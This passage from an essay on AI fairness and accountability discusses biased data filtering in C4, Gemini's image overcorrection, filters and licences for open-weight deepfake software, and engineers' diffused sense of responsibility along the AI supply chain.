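Filters meant to remove abuse can also remove the speech of the people they are supposed to protect. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) studied a list of banned words that Google researchers used to clean C4, a large collection of web pages for training language models. The list removed 42 per cent of the pages in African-American English, compared with 6.2 per cent of those in White American English. It also removed many harmless pages that mentioned gay or lesbian people. A model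 that uses the remaining text is trained on less African-American English, which could make it worse at judging a letter written in that dialect.

A correction can also go too far. Google had tuned its chatbot Gemini to show a range of people in its images, because image generators often produce stereotypes. In February 2024 users found that Gemini did this even when it made no sense, such as in pictures of German soldiers from the Second World War. Google paused all images of people and began to restore them about six months later. The pause stopped the mistakes but took the feature away from users who had had no trouble with it. Google could have found the fault earlier by testing prompts about particular times and places as well as general prompts such as "a doctor".

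Some safeguards make unfairness harder to study. OpenAI's usage policies ban "unsolicited safety testing", which may rule out tests for bias unless the company offers researchers a safe harbour. The ban on inferring sensitive attributes protects people from profiling, but it could also stop an employer from estimating whether its rankings disadvantage a racial group. OpenAI can grant exceptions to its partners, but that does little to help independent researchers.

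Strict safeguards may also drive users to models that have none. Developers of open-source software often raise this objection, and it deserves attention because these users can switch to open-weight models.

### After an open-weight release

Widder, Nafus and colleagues (2022), in *Limits and Possibilities for “Ethical AI” in Open Source*, interviewed 11 people involved in an open-source project for making deepfakes, including the developers mentioned earlier who called their software just a tool. The harm from deepfakes fell mostly on women. A 2019 study had found that 96 per cent of deepfakes online were pornography made without consent, nearly all of it showing women.

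The project's leaders opposed such uses but decided against building in a filter, because anyone could remove it from the code and they feared that users would move to a copy without the project's rules or moderators. Another participant thought a filter would stop many people, because most of those who want this kind of pornography care little about how the software works. The study did not test either prediction. The Grok case offers some support for the second prediction, since a huge number of people made sexual images when it took no skill. Even a removable filter is therefore probably worth having, though determined users will get round it.

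The leaders had other ways to discourage abuse. They refused to give technical help to people making pornography and banned those who asked for it from their forums. One leader sometimes learned about such uses from crash reports, but tried not to read those details because the reports were useful for improving the software. So developers can still receive some evidence of harm when their software runs on other people's computers. A lab that offers support for an open-weight model should decide in advance what its staff will do with such evidence.

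Websites that host the files can also apply pressure. GitHub, where developers share code, put the project behind a login page. To get the login requirement removed, the project's leaders adopted a code of conduct and helped to clear pornographic images from its pages. The pressure worked, but GitHub apparently applied it unevenly. The leaders complained that a rival project linked to a pornographic website without facing the same restrictions. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) notes that GitHub had also hosted developers of deepfake software for many years.

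Labs can also control use through licences. The licence for Grok 2, an open-weight model, allows commercial use only by companies that follow xAI's acceptable use policy, and xAI can revoke it. This gives xAI a legal means of acting against a recruitment company it knows is misusing the model, but does not help it find such a company. The open-source movement also rejects such conditions on principle. According to Stack Overflow's *Can you stop your open source project from being used for evil* (2022), the Free Software Foundation argues that a licence should not forbid using software even for torture, because the ban would be unenforceable and developers could never agree on which uses to forbid.

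The best response after an open-weight release depends on the kind of harm. Widder and colleagues distinguish between harm from how people build a system and harm from how they use it. Openness helps with the first, because outsiders can inspect and repair the software, but it makes the second harder to stop. The dialect penalty comes mostly from how the model was built. The lab could release a corrected model, ask the main hosting sites to offer it by default, and contact the commercial users it knows about. Few employers want a biased ranking, so many would have reason to switch. People who use a model to make fake nude images of women have no such reason, so the lab must rely more on hosting sites, app stores and the police to stop them.

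*Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* (Ada Lovelace Institute, 2023) suggests that policymakers consider how a model is released when they decide who should address harms, because so much depends on it. For an open-weight model, this again favours duties that apply before release.

### How engineers see their part

These remedies require someone to accept responsibility for the problem. For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 AI engineers, researchers and managers in companies, universities and open-source projects. Participants generally acknowledged that AI could do harm but thought someone else should deal with it, usually at another stage of development.

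Widder and Nafus trace this partly to modularity, the practice of building software from self-contained parts. Programmers can use a part without knowing how it works inside, which lets them divide up the work and move faster. But programmers who get used to ignoring the inside of other people's code can also come to ignore how that code affects people.

Participants' excuses varied with their position in the chain. A researcher who had developed a general way to improve models saw no concern beyond the usual ways of abusing machine learning. Another participant compared the situation to building pipe-making machines and learning that a customer had used the pipe for gun barrels. In the middle of the chain, an engineer who had assembled a machine translation demo did not think it was his job to address bias, because customers cared about speed and accuracy scores. He expected the next engineer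 to know about bias and held the client who deployed the service ultimately responsible. Closer to the customer, a technical lead who built virtual-reality software for defence companies was glad that programme managers dealt with the clients.

Each of these people had a point. The researcher could not list every use, and the translation engineer did not know who would rely on the demonstration. But if everyone reasons this way, nobody tests the finished system for bias, and the final client may assume that the suppliers already have. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Struckman and colleagues, 2025) calls the result a "nobody's fault" environment and adds that poor record-keeping makes it difficult to find where the failure occurred or which company can fix it. Regulators can sometimes act against a company in the middle, as when the US communications regulator fined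 Lingo Telecom $1 million for transmitting AI-generated calls that imitated President Biden. Such a fine depends on tracing the calls, and it is much harder to trace a bias that may have come from the training data, the model or the customer's prompt.

The interviews show how some engineers think, but not how common these views are. Only 27 people took part, 26 of them men, and the interviews took place before ChatGPT made general chatbots widespread. A large lab that trains a model and runs its own chatbot also has fewer outsiders to blame, but its staff can still pass responsibility among themselves. The training team may leave dialect bias to the product team, which may leave it to the policy team, which may decide that the usage policy makes it the customer's responsibility.

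Widder and Nafus want engineers to start from the working relationships they have or could build. They do not think longer checklists will solve the problem, because checklists often ask engineers to foresee uses they know little about. The translation engineer, for instance, could not predict every client's needs but could have told the next team which kinds of bias nobody had tested. At a lab, the person who receives reports of unfair rankings could have a named contact on the training team who must reply.

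The public seems unwilling to leave such matters to companies. In a 2025 survey of 3,513 UK residents by the Ada Lovelace and Alan Turing Institutes, 88 per cent thought it important that the government or regulators could stop the use of an AI product that posed a risk of serious harm. The question was about the power to intervene, so the result does not show whether people would expect the lab, the florist or both to compensate a rejected applicant.
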